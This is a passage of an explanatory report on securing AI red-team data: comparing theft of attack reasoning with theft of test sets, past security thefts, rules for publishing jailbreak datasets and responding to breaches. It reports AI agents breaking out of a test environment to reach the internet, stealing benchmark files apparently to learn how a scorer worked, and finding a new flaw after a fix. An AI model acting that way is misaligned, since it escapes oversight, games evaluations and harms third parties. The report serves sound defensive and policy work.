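Researchers could run a more direct experiment by blocking a set of known attacks and asking two groups to find replacements. Both groups would get the old attacks and the same number of tries, but only one would get the testers' notes. The researchers could use MHJ, which includes a tester's note with each conversation.

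## Whether stolen attack reasoning is worse than a stolen test set

Nobody can say how much a tester's notes add to the attacks until somebody runs an experiment like that. People who hold evaluation data still have to decide what to guard most closely, and there is a good argument for choosing attack reasoning.

### The case for guarding attack reasoning first

If a thief takes the payroll test, the university group can replace it by writing 500 new tasks. This takes a lot of work, and scores from after the theft become doubtful, but the new test will measure payroll repair as well as the old one did. The payroll company can block every attack described in its stolen red-team notes, but the thief will still know why those attacks worked. That knowledge could be used to send employees' wages to the wrong bank account, or to harm customers of another company whose assistant has the same weakness.

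| | Stolen test set | Stolen attack reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | People who rely on the scores | Users of any system with the same weakness |
| How long the loss lasts | Until the owner replaces the test | Until developers fix the underlying weakness |
| Whether the owner can undo it | Mostly, by writing new items and retesting | Only in part, because the thief keeps the knowledge |
| How far it generalises | To that test and sometimes to similar ones | Possibly to new attacks and other models |
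| What is already public | Little, if the owner kept the test secret | Many techniques, but not the testers' own notes |

Some arithmetic makes the claim more exact. Suppose an attacker needs A attempts to find a working attack using everything already public, and B attempts with the stolen notes as well. The defender blocks each attack as it appears, so the attacker has to find n replacements before the defender fixes the underlying weakness. The notes then save:

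attempts saved = n·(A − B)

Participants in the 2026 competition against AI agents needed about 31 attempts for each success. If stolen notes on the attack reasoning cut that to 10, a made-up figure, an attacker who had to replace a blocked attack 20 times would save 420 attempts. A stolen attack without notes would save about 31 attempts once, and nothing after the defender blocked it.

The formula counts only what the theft adds to what an attacker could already do. Maple and colleagues apply a similar test when deciding what to publish, asking whether a piece of information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They also ask whether lack of information is what holds attackers back, since someone who can't get the ingredients for a poison gains little from another recipe. Even saving an attacker four hundred attempts matters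 little if each success only makes a chatbot rude.

### Three thefts from ordinary computer security

Nobody has measured A − B for a real red team's notes. Ordinary computer security has a longer history of similar thefts, and three of them show how much of the harm came from finished tools and how much from knowledge.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing hacking tools and offered the full collection to the highest bidder. According to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, the exploits had been stolen from the US National Security Agency. The group published a large set of them on 14 April 2017, according to *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

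Most of the flaws had patches by then. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) lists twelve of the tools. Microsoft had already fixed the flaws behind nine of them, and the other three did not work on any product version it still supported. An update released on 14 March fixed the flaws behind four of the tools, including EternalBlue.

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May, 28 days after the tools came out and 59 days after the update. It used EternalBlue and was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment. MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) reports that it locked more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries.

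In England, the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS), according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). NHS England estimated that the trusts cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The attack locked computers at 34 of the 80 trusts, while others had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Every infected NHS organisation either had not installed the Windows update or was running a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the update was available. The outbreak could have been worse if a security researcher had not found and activated a kill switch that evening.

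Finished tools did this damage, even though a patch existed. However, at least one capable attacker did not need the leak. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes an espionage group that used a variant of one of the tools against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the April 2017 leak. Symantec thinks the group may have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it captured while the original owners used them.

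The leak gave that group little, but Symantec reports that many other attackers rushed to use the published tools. A theft can therefore cause enormous harm even if it adds almost nothing to what the best attackers can do. In the formula, A differs for each attacker, and publication matters most to attackers for whom A is large. A thief who keeps the file private, however, may already be among the most capable.

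The second theft did far less visible damage. On 8 December 2020, the security company FireEye announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen the tools its red team used to test clients' networks. FireEye (2020) said that many of the tools were already public and that none exploited a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch because the software's maker doesn't know about it. FireEye released hundreds of countermeasures, mostly rules for detecting the tools, and a list of flaws for other organisations to patch. It did not expect the theft to improve the attacker's abilities much.

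FireEye said it had not seen anyone use its stolen tools, and CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) said the agency had received no reports of malicious use. Both statements came too early to rule out later use, and FireEye had a commercial interest in reassuring its clients. But *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) quotes press coverage that judged FireEye's tools less useful to a thief than the NSA's. The NSA had built its tools as weapons, while FireEye had based its own largely on malware already seen in other attacks. According to the coverage, attacks with the stolen NSA tools cost more than $10 billion.

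The third theft is the closest to a theft of attack reasoning, because the thief took descriptions of flaws. Someone broke into a privileged account on Bugzilla, which Mozilla uses to track faults in its Firefox browser. The account's owner had apparently used the same password on another website that was breached. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) reports that the intruder had access since at least September 2014 and opened 185 non-public reports, 53 of them about severe vulnerabilities.

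Mozilla had already released fixes for 43 of the 53 flaws when the intruder read about them. The other ten were still unpatched, and stayed that way for periods ranging from less than a week to 335 days. Mozilla knows of only one that was exploited. An attacker used the stolen information about it to collect private data from Firefox users visiting a Russian news site. Mozilla patched that flaw on 6 August 2015, less than 36 days after the intruder read about it.

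An earlier repair may have limited the harm. *On the Right Fix, and Why the Bugzilla Breach Made Me Proud* (bholley, 2016), a Mozilla engineer's account, reports that the thief searched in particular for confused deputy flaws, in which an attacker tricks a program into using its own privileges on the attacker's behalf. A payroll assistant makes much the same mistake when it follows an emailed instruction to change a bank account.

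Mozilla had spent a year from October 2013 changing Firefox so that such mistakes would no longer be dangerous, instead of only fixing each one reported. bholley argues that fixing a single instance can do more harm than good, because it shows attackers what pattern to look for elsewhere. The wider repair would probably have defeated both the sample attacks in the stolen reports and variations on them. bholley is proud of the project and may be generous about it, but a defender can make n small this way, because a thief's understanding of a weakness is of little use once the weakness is gone.

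In these cases, harm depended more on whether users had a fix than on whether the thief had tools or knowledge. Many Windows users hadn't installed one in 2017, and Firefox users couldn't have installed one before August 2015. FireEye's tools relied on flaws that organisations could already patch. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest asking how quickly a fix could reach the people at risk. People who run downloadable models are in much the same position as those Windows users, except that they may not have a patch to install.

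It is less clear whether AI developers can block a whole class of attacks, as Mozilla did. The Grok update that FAR.AI tested blocked attacks in one subject but not in the other four.

### What a capable attacker could find without the theft

Anyone can download large collections of jailbreaks. Hossain and colleagues list earlier public collections, including one of 262,000 examples and another of 46,800 prompts with replies. They took their attack strategies from the larger one and released the prompts they built from those strategies. An attacker can already read all this, so many of the techniques in a stolen file will be familiar.

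The number of known attacks can be misleading, though. In the MLCommons tests, known attacks hardly changed the average rate of unsafe replies from the larger models. If public attacks don't work on a well-defended system, a private file of attacks that do work on it is more valuable.

Attackers can also use AI to rediscover what they might otherwise steal. In *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents two hours per run to find and exploit flaws in 13 Android apps. To identify the flaw an agent had used, they replayed its attack on versions of the app with and without that flaw. Of the 24 reference flaws they compared against, 23 were new discoveries from building and running the benchmark.

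If a thief had stolen a list of all 24, its value would have depended on which agent the thief already had:

| Agent's model | Flaws the agent found | Flaws a stolen list would add |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 15 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 18 |
| All five together | 19 | 5 |

The best agent could have reproduced more than half of the stolen list by itself. This share may be too high, because the list includes flaws that the agents found during the evaluation. But an attacker might have found more with more time, or by getting around the refusals that stopped the two Claude agents in 25% and 42% of their runs.

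Flaws that are easy to find are the first to lose their value to a thief. Three of the flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs, and all five agents found the same four. The agents found seven of the 19 flaws only in runs where they could read the app's source code. A red team with inside access may likewise record weaknesses that outsiders would struggle to find.

Rediscovery has become much faster since the Mozilla theft. Zhang and colleagues report that Mozilla credited Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150. In 2025, Mozilla released 20 to 30 security fixes a month. An attacker with a model like that would have less reason to break into Bugzilla, although Anthropic initially restricted access to Mythos Preview.

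Suppose automation reduces A from 31 attempts to 12 while B stays at 10. Over 20 replacements, the stolen notes would save 40 attempts instead of 420. But an automated attacker might read the notes too, which would lower B and could keep the gap wide. These experiments measured the discovery of software flaws, so they don't show how quickly an agent could rediscover a red team's jailbreaks.

OpenAI's agents provided an accidental example of an attacker getting past a fix. In early July 2026, the company repaired the internal service that the agents had compromised. OpenAI reports that on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents began using a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service to reach the internet.

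OpenAI notes that the research model behind most of the attack had been in training while agents could still misuse the service in earlier ways. The model may have learned something then that helped it get past the fix, much as stolen attack reasoning might help a thief. It may equally have been capable enough to find the second flaw without that experience. The incident alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

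### When a stolen test does more harm

A stolen test set can harm people with no connection to the test, just as a stolen attack can, because some tests decide whether a dangerous model reaches the public. A developer could use a stolen answer key to make its model fail a test of hacking ability, then release the model without safeguards. The argument for protecting attack reasoning before test sets assumes that a stolen test mainly damages a measurement, which is true of the payroll test but not of tests like this one.

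A new test could reveal that a released model is unsafe and lead the company to withdraw it or add safeguards, if the company hosts the model itself. If the developer had released the weights for download, nobody could recall the copies. This is a possible harm, but there is no publicly documented case of a developer using a stolen answer key to get an unsafe model released.

A stolen test can also reveal information that stays useful after its questions are replaced, such as how its scorer works. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research concluded that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. If the university group replaces all its tasks but keeps the scorer, a thief who knows what the scorer overlooks can exploit those gaps in the new test too. To prevent this, the group would also have to change the scorer, which would make scores on the old and new tests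 harder to compare.

### Answer keys that are also attacks

Some tests don't fit the comparison, because a correct answer is itself an attack. One is ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI was running in July. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the vulnerabilities in it affected widely used software, including the Linux kernel and V8, a JavaScript engine. *ExploitGym* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, with a two-hour limit for each task. The transcripts of the best model's runs could therefore contain well over a hundred working exploits.

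These exploits have limits as weapons. The researchers had switched off standard defences, and the models solved far fewer tasks with them on. Because the flaws are known, computers without the latest updates are most at risk, as they were with EternalBlue.

Much of the material in attack benchmarks is already public. About 80% of the 430 tasks in *CyberDualEval* (2026) come from two public sources, Exploit-DB (135 tasks) and Vulhub (207). The researchers had validated the exploit stage for only 86 tasks, so a thief might gain more from learning which exploits work than from the exploits themselves.

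A benchmark for finding *new* flaws is more dangerous. When Zhang and colleagues published their results, the maintainers of the apps had confirmed 12 of the 23 new flaws and patched 7. One of the 7 was in Home Assistant, which controls household devices. It allowed a malicious app to forge the phone's location, which could unlock the owner's front door. Until a flaw is patched, the transcript of the run that found it is as sensitive as one of Mozilla's open bug reports. The transcript also contains a tested exploit, and the evaluator may not yet know that the flaw exists.

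A patch can reveal as much as an exploit because it shows where the flaw was, so *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) withholds patches as well as exploit instructions and raw transcripts until disclosure is finished. CyberGym has been easier to access. Jingxuan He, who worked on it and on the newer ExploitGym, told Doan and Anderson that many copies of CyberGym exist, including one in the unsecured Modal environment that OpenAI's agents used.

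For this kind of answer key, it is also debatable whether finished attacks or general knowledge is more dangerous. *ExploitBench* (2026) notes that turning a flaw into a working exploit is a separate skill from triggering it. A thief needs that skill if the stolen material only describes the flaw, but not if it includes the exploit. *FORGE* (2026), which presents a system that builds vulnerable programs and attacks them, acknowledges that the system's scripts and attack logs include working exploits. To reduce the risk, the system stores general patterns of weakness instead of complete attacks on particular targets, which implies that general knowledge is the less dangerous of the two.

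Both views can be right, depending on the thief's skill. An unskilled thief can use a finished exploit immediately but may be unable to use notes on why it works. A skilled thief can adapt an exploit, and may often need to. *CrossPloit* (2026) is a benchmark built from tested exploits for 45 flaws in Python web applications and earlier versions of the same software. The original exploits worked unchanged on 22 of those versions. In 127 other cases, an AI agent has to adapt one. Notes on why the exploit works would presumably help, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much.

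If someone stole a key like this, replacing the questions would restore trust in the scores, but the thief would still have the exploits. The owner therefore has to protect the key as an attack dataset.

### When each side is right

Stolen attack reasoning is worse than a stolen test set if the test measures an ordinary skill and the notes explain a weakness that developers can't soon fix, especially in models that people have already downloaded. The loss is greater if the testers had access that outsiders lack, because outsiders couldn't easily rediscover what the testers learned. The evidence for this is indirect. WannaCry showed how much damage an attack can do when a fix exists but many people haven't installed it, and the Mozilla theft showed that knowledge of a flaw can be enough to enable an attack. The experiments with written strategies make it plausible that a red team's notes would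 help an attacker find new jailbreaks, but this hasn't been demonstrated.

A stolen test set is worse than a stolen attack file if a release decision depends on the test score and the attack file contains mostly familiar techniques against a model that its developer can update. Researchers have measured some of what this comparison depends on, including the size of the public collections and how many software flaws AI agents can rediscover. The most serious risk, that a developer uses the answer key to get a dangerous model released, is supported only by argument and calculation.

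Who obtains a stolen file can matter more than whether it contains attack reasoning or test answers. An answer key to a test of hacking ability helps a criminal little unless it contains exploits, and a developer trying to pass the test may have no use for a file of jailbreaks. If the thief publishes the file, both the criminal and the developer can read it.

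## Deciding what attack data to publish, and responding when it is stolen

Red teams and researchers also publish attacks on purpose so that developers can fix the weaknesses and outsiders can check the results, but criminals can read the published attacks too. Anyone who holds an attack dataset therefore has to decide which parts to release and what to do if somebody steals the rest.

### The MLCommons criteria

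Maple and colleagues explain how they decided what attack data to publish for the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, which tests eight downloadable models with known attacks. They list five things to consider about a weakness: how severe it is, how well it transfers to other systems, how easily an attacker could exploit it many times, whether somebody can fix it, and its downstream consequences. They don't weight these factors, so two careful people could reach different decisions about the same file.

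People deciding what attack data to publish treat every release as irreversible, because nobody can recall a published result, and judge it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. For each type of harmful content, they ask whether it has any lawful use and how skilled its likely misusers are.

Under these rules, a benchmark's owner may publish aggregate results, the versions of the systems tested, broad attack categories, scoring methods and cleaned examples. The owner should withhold exact prompts, reusable templates, automation code and detailed settings. MLCommons reserves the withheld material for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attacks, so the review was not fully independent.

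Suppose the payroll company has 200 emails that made its assistant credit the sender with an extra day's holiday. Suppose also that a university laboratory has 40 templates that made five models, two of them downloadable, explain how to make a disease spread more easily. The laboratory also kept the models' replies.

| | Holiday emails | Disease templates |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Some staff take too much leave | Many people could die |
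| Transferability | Failed on two competing products | Worked on all five models |
| Scalability | One day's leave per email | A program can insert any request |
| Patchability | The company has fixed its assistant | Nobody can fix copies that people have already downloaded |
| Consequences | Other developers can check for the same fault | Attackers could reuse the templates for other weapons |

The company can publish its emails after removing employees' names. It might withhold 50 of them for later tests, in case developers train on the rest. The laboratory should publish only the number of templates, their broad categories and a success rate averaged over the five models. It should send the templates to the developers privately.

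The first decision would be harder if the emails had also worked on a competitor's assistant. The company should then wait for the competitor to fix the vulnerability, but the criteria don't specify how long to wait if the competitor does nothing.

The decision to publish doesn't depend only on how severe the harm is. Material on child sexual exploitation has no lawful purpose, but child-safety experts told MLCommons that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons expects to publish those results once it can give margins of error, which it can't do yet because its automated judge makes too many mistakes and the benchmark has only 24 original requests per category. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. Pooling keeps attackers from learning which model is weakest,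 but customers can't find out either.

### What researchers release in practice

Many researchers publish all their attack data. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models, comes with JailbreakDB, a public collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. The prompts come from earlier releases, so publishing them together reveals few secrets, but it saves attackers the work of gathering them. Hossain and colleagues complain in *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) that most earlier collections don't record how each prompt was made. They released their 114,000 prompts with that record, which makes the work easier to reproduce but also to imitate.

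The full release of the benchmark in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is harder to justify. The benchmark contains 213 attacks on agents that load "skills", which are add-on packages of instructions and programs. Each attack spreads a harmful change across several skills that look harmless separately. The attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average across three agent systems and eight models, and existing scanners often missed them. Anyone can download the cases and run them. An attacker would still have to persuade a victim to install at least two altered skills, and defenders need examples to build better scanners. But the attacks transfer well between systems and models and are hard to block, so the MLCommons criteria would favour withholding the working cases.

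Some researchers remove the most sensitive parts from attack data before publishing it. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) releases attack templates with a blank in place of the harmful request. This removes the part an attacker can most easily replace. The template itself gets past the safeguards, and MLCommons would withhold it. Scale AI instead removed the models' replies from MHJ and also checked the dataset against US export controls, according to a review in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026).

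Others restrict who can have the data. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) describes 1,554 prompts, most of them from earlier datasets. The team plans to publish the code but give the prompts only to "bona fide researchers" who ask for them and are doing defensive work. The maintainers of the four source datasets get 14 days to review the release first. Two of those datasets already let anyone redistribute their prompts, so the restriction mainly protects the work of sorting and checking them. The team also avoided creating some hazardous material by asking models to label the prompts rather than write the malicious programs.

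*ADVERSA* (2026) publishes results from attacks on models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but withholds the prompts that worked, though researchers can request them. None of the three companies received a warning before publication, on the grounds that the general techniques were already well known. This is hard to reconcile with withholding the prompts. If the exact wording would help an attacker, it would probably help the companies too, and sending it to them would have taken very little effort.

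Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI handled this better. They sent their full report to leading developers before publishing a redacted version, and governments, AI safety institutes, developers and "established security researchers" can request the full report by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

### Biological, chemical and nuclear material

Deciding what to publish about weapons evaluations is particularly difficult because the public has good reason to want evidence that a model is safe, but that evidence may itself be dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. It asks developers to report details such as the number of questions, the grading method, how human experts scored, and which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It also asks for a sample question with the model's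 response.

If a detail could help someone misuse a model, the developer should leave it out of the public report, give it to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that party in the report. Readers still can't check the detail themselves, but they no longer have to rely on the developer alone. The first version of the standard doesn't cover nuclear evaluations, although McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to other fields would be fairly easy.

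Several developers already share details of their tests privately with national institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Institutes also share attacks with developers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment with 28 jailbreaks, which came from published research, expert red-teamers at the British and American institutes, and Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. This sharing lets a developer test new models against attacks the public may never see, but it also leaves copies with more organisations.

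FAR.AI and MLCommons made different decisions about weapons results. FAR.AI published the number of universal jailbreaks it found for each named model in five fields, including biological weapons and a combined radiological and nuclear category. The difference is partly reasonable, since FAR.AI tested hosted models, whose developers can add filters after a warning. But Timm and colleagues themselves warn that terrorists refused by one model could look for another that would help, and their results show which models to try. Naming the models also puts public pressure on the developers with the weakest safeguards, which pooled figures would not do.

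### Fingerprints of flaws that nobody has fixed

People who withhold their findings may still want to prove that they have them. When Anthropic first described what Claude Mythos Preview could do, over 99% of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could describe very few of them. Anthropic now publishes a hash commitment for each flaw it has reported or plans to report, which lets it prove later that it had the finding without revealing the details now.

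Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the method. The company writes a structured document about the flaw, including the name of the software, the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the test exploit. It then computes the document's SHA-3-512 fingerprint. The public sees more as the process continues:

| Stage | What Anthropic makes public |
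|---|---|
| Before it tells the maintainer | The fingerprint and the commitment date |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure period ends | Also the software's name, the type of flaw and normally the original document |

At the last stage, anyone can check the document against its fingerprint. The long written description makes the contents impractical to guess before then. If Anthropic changes the document, it has to make a new entry, and it keeps the old fingerprint on the list, marked as withdrawn.

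A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the flaw is real or when Anthropic found it. Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint (Anthropic, 2026). To prove the date, an outsider needs a copy of the list saved at the time.

On 2 November 2026, the list had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its reports without that check. It lowered some totals in November after finding duplicates.

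Publishing a fingerprint doesn't ensure that the owner reveals the document on time. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written about three weeks after the list appeared, Garrity counted ten flaws that had passed the company's 90-day deadline without being revealed. A flaw that Anthropic had already publicised was missing from the list, though its identifier now appears on the dashboard. Garrity also found the deadlines confusing, because under the policy details were due as soon as a patch came out, but full technical details were subject to a 45-day wait.

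Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens these periods for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. The company will aim to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out, if sooner. It will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. It can extend the deadlines, and it aims for seven days if attackers are already using a flaw. Shorter deadlines may hurry maintainers and warn users sooner, but if maintainers don't get faster, more flaws will become public before they are fixed.

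The fingerprints are safe to publish, but the documents they identify would be very valuable to a thief. When someone broke into Mozilla's Bugzilla, ten of the severe flaws described in the stolen reports were still unpatched. Anthropic may hold documents on more than four thousand such flaws.

A red team could use the same method for jailbreaks by publishing a fingerprint of its attack file before contacting a developer. If the developer later denied the weakness, the team could show the file to an auditor. Maple and colleagues suggest timestamped submissions for much the same purpose. A jailbreak can be very short, so the team should add random bytes to the file before fingerprinting it, to stop others from guessing the text and checking it against the fingerprint.

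### Openness and vetted access

Published attacks can help defenders. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) say in *AutoRed* that developers can make models safer by training them on the attacks their system generates. Publishing those attacks also carries a risk, because the harder set succeeded against GPT-4o about 82% of the time, even though the system had refined the attacks against small downloadable models.

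Openness also makes false safety claims harder to sustain. McCaslin and colleagues point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. If a developer or evaluator publishes only a success rate, readers can't tell whether the attacks were weak or the judge was wrong. The public benchmark JailbreakBench requires open attack files for this reason. Maple and colleagues reply that developers can train on open prompts and tune their models to an open judge, which raises scores without making the models safer.

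Restrictions can shut out the people who most need help. A student or a small payroll firm may not count as an "established" or "bona fide" researcher, even if the firm uses one of the vulnerable models. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July 2026, when it tried to use commercial AI models to analyse records of the break-in. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used the downloadable model GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. The company advised other defenders to have a suitable model ready before an incident, but said the episode was not an argument against safeguards.

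OpenAI afterwards added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in OpenAI (2026) for open collaboration and broad access for every defender. Vetting can solve the problem Hugging Face had only if defenders are approved before an emergency.

Staged release is a good compromise for attacks on hosted models. The affected developers see the attacks first, then vetted researchers, then the public once there is a fix. With downloadable models, public release may never come, because old copies stay vulnerable. Every recipient can also leak the material. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos in April 2026, when Anthropic was limiting access to selected organisations.

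Researchers can usually publish their methods, error rates and overall results straight away. Working attacks need more caution, but a small, little-known research group should be able to get access to them by showing how it will use them.

### What to do after a theft

If someone steals the payroll company's red-team file, the company should find out what the thief read, warn the affected developers, block the attacks, test for variants and decide what to tell the public. The closest real case in AI is the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents took benchmark files that may have contained working attacks.

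| Step | What the companies did in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Find out what the thief read | Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its logs |
| Warn those affected | Both companies contacted or promised to contact affected organisations |
| Block the exposed attacks | Hugging Face closed the way in, which doesn't block attacks in the stolen files |
| Test for variants | Neither company's July statement describes this |
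| Inform the public | Both companies published statements and later updates |

Hugging Face used AI agents to review more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when it would normally have expected the work to take days. Without good logs, the payroll company would have to assume that the thief had read everything.

Canaries can help when logs are missing, as they did in the Dragos experiment. A key planted in the red-team file could alert the company to a theft, though it wouldn't show which attacks the thief had read.

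An evaluator may also need to work out which customers a fault affected. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, had to do this after models reached the internet from a test environment that should have been isolated. It fixed the fault and notified those affected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that evaluators be able to tell a customer months later whether its test used a faulty configuration. Similar records would show the payroll company which products and versions each stolen attack had worked on.

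The company should warn developers beyond those in its file, because attacks often transfer to other models. In the July case, OpenAI reported the flaw its agents had exploited to the software's maker, and said it was notifying the owners of other services where agents had used exposed credentials. These warnings were about the break-in, not stolen jailbreaks. FAR.AI already reports jailbreaks to developers, and red teams could do the same after a theft.

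Hugging Face revoked credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and closed the routes the agents had used to get in. These steps protect a victim from further theft, but the payroll company would also have to protect everyone vulnerable to the attacks in its file. FireEye tried to do that with its countermeasures in 2020. For stolen jailbreaks, the equivalent would be filters and test cases sent privately to each developer.

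Testing for variants of an attack is still only a recommendation. Timm and colleagues advise developers to turn each jailbreak they discover into a reusable template for future tests. The payroll company could ask its testers to spend a week trying to get past each new filter, using the same notes the thief has. OpenAI's agents found a second flaw in a repaired service the day after tests resumed, so blocking one attack is weak evidence that the underlying problem is fixed.

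An organization may have to make its first public statement before the facts are clear. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days after stopping it, while it was still checking whether customer data was affected. OpenAI was more definite about the target in its first statement, saying that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Later evidence made both the contents of the files and the agents' main aim less certain. Fortune (2026) still described the details as piecemeal eight days after OpenAI's statement.

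The payroll company should therefore separate what it knows from what it suspects, and correct its statement publicly if it turns out to be wrong. It should name the affected products and tell customers how to protect themselves, for example by requiring a person to approve every change of bank account. It should not publish the attacks while they still work. But if the thief posts the file online, the company should immediately give defenders the details they need, because attackers already have them.
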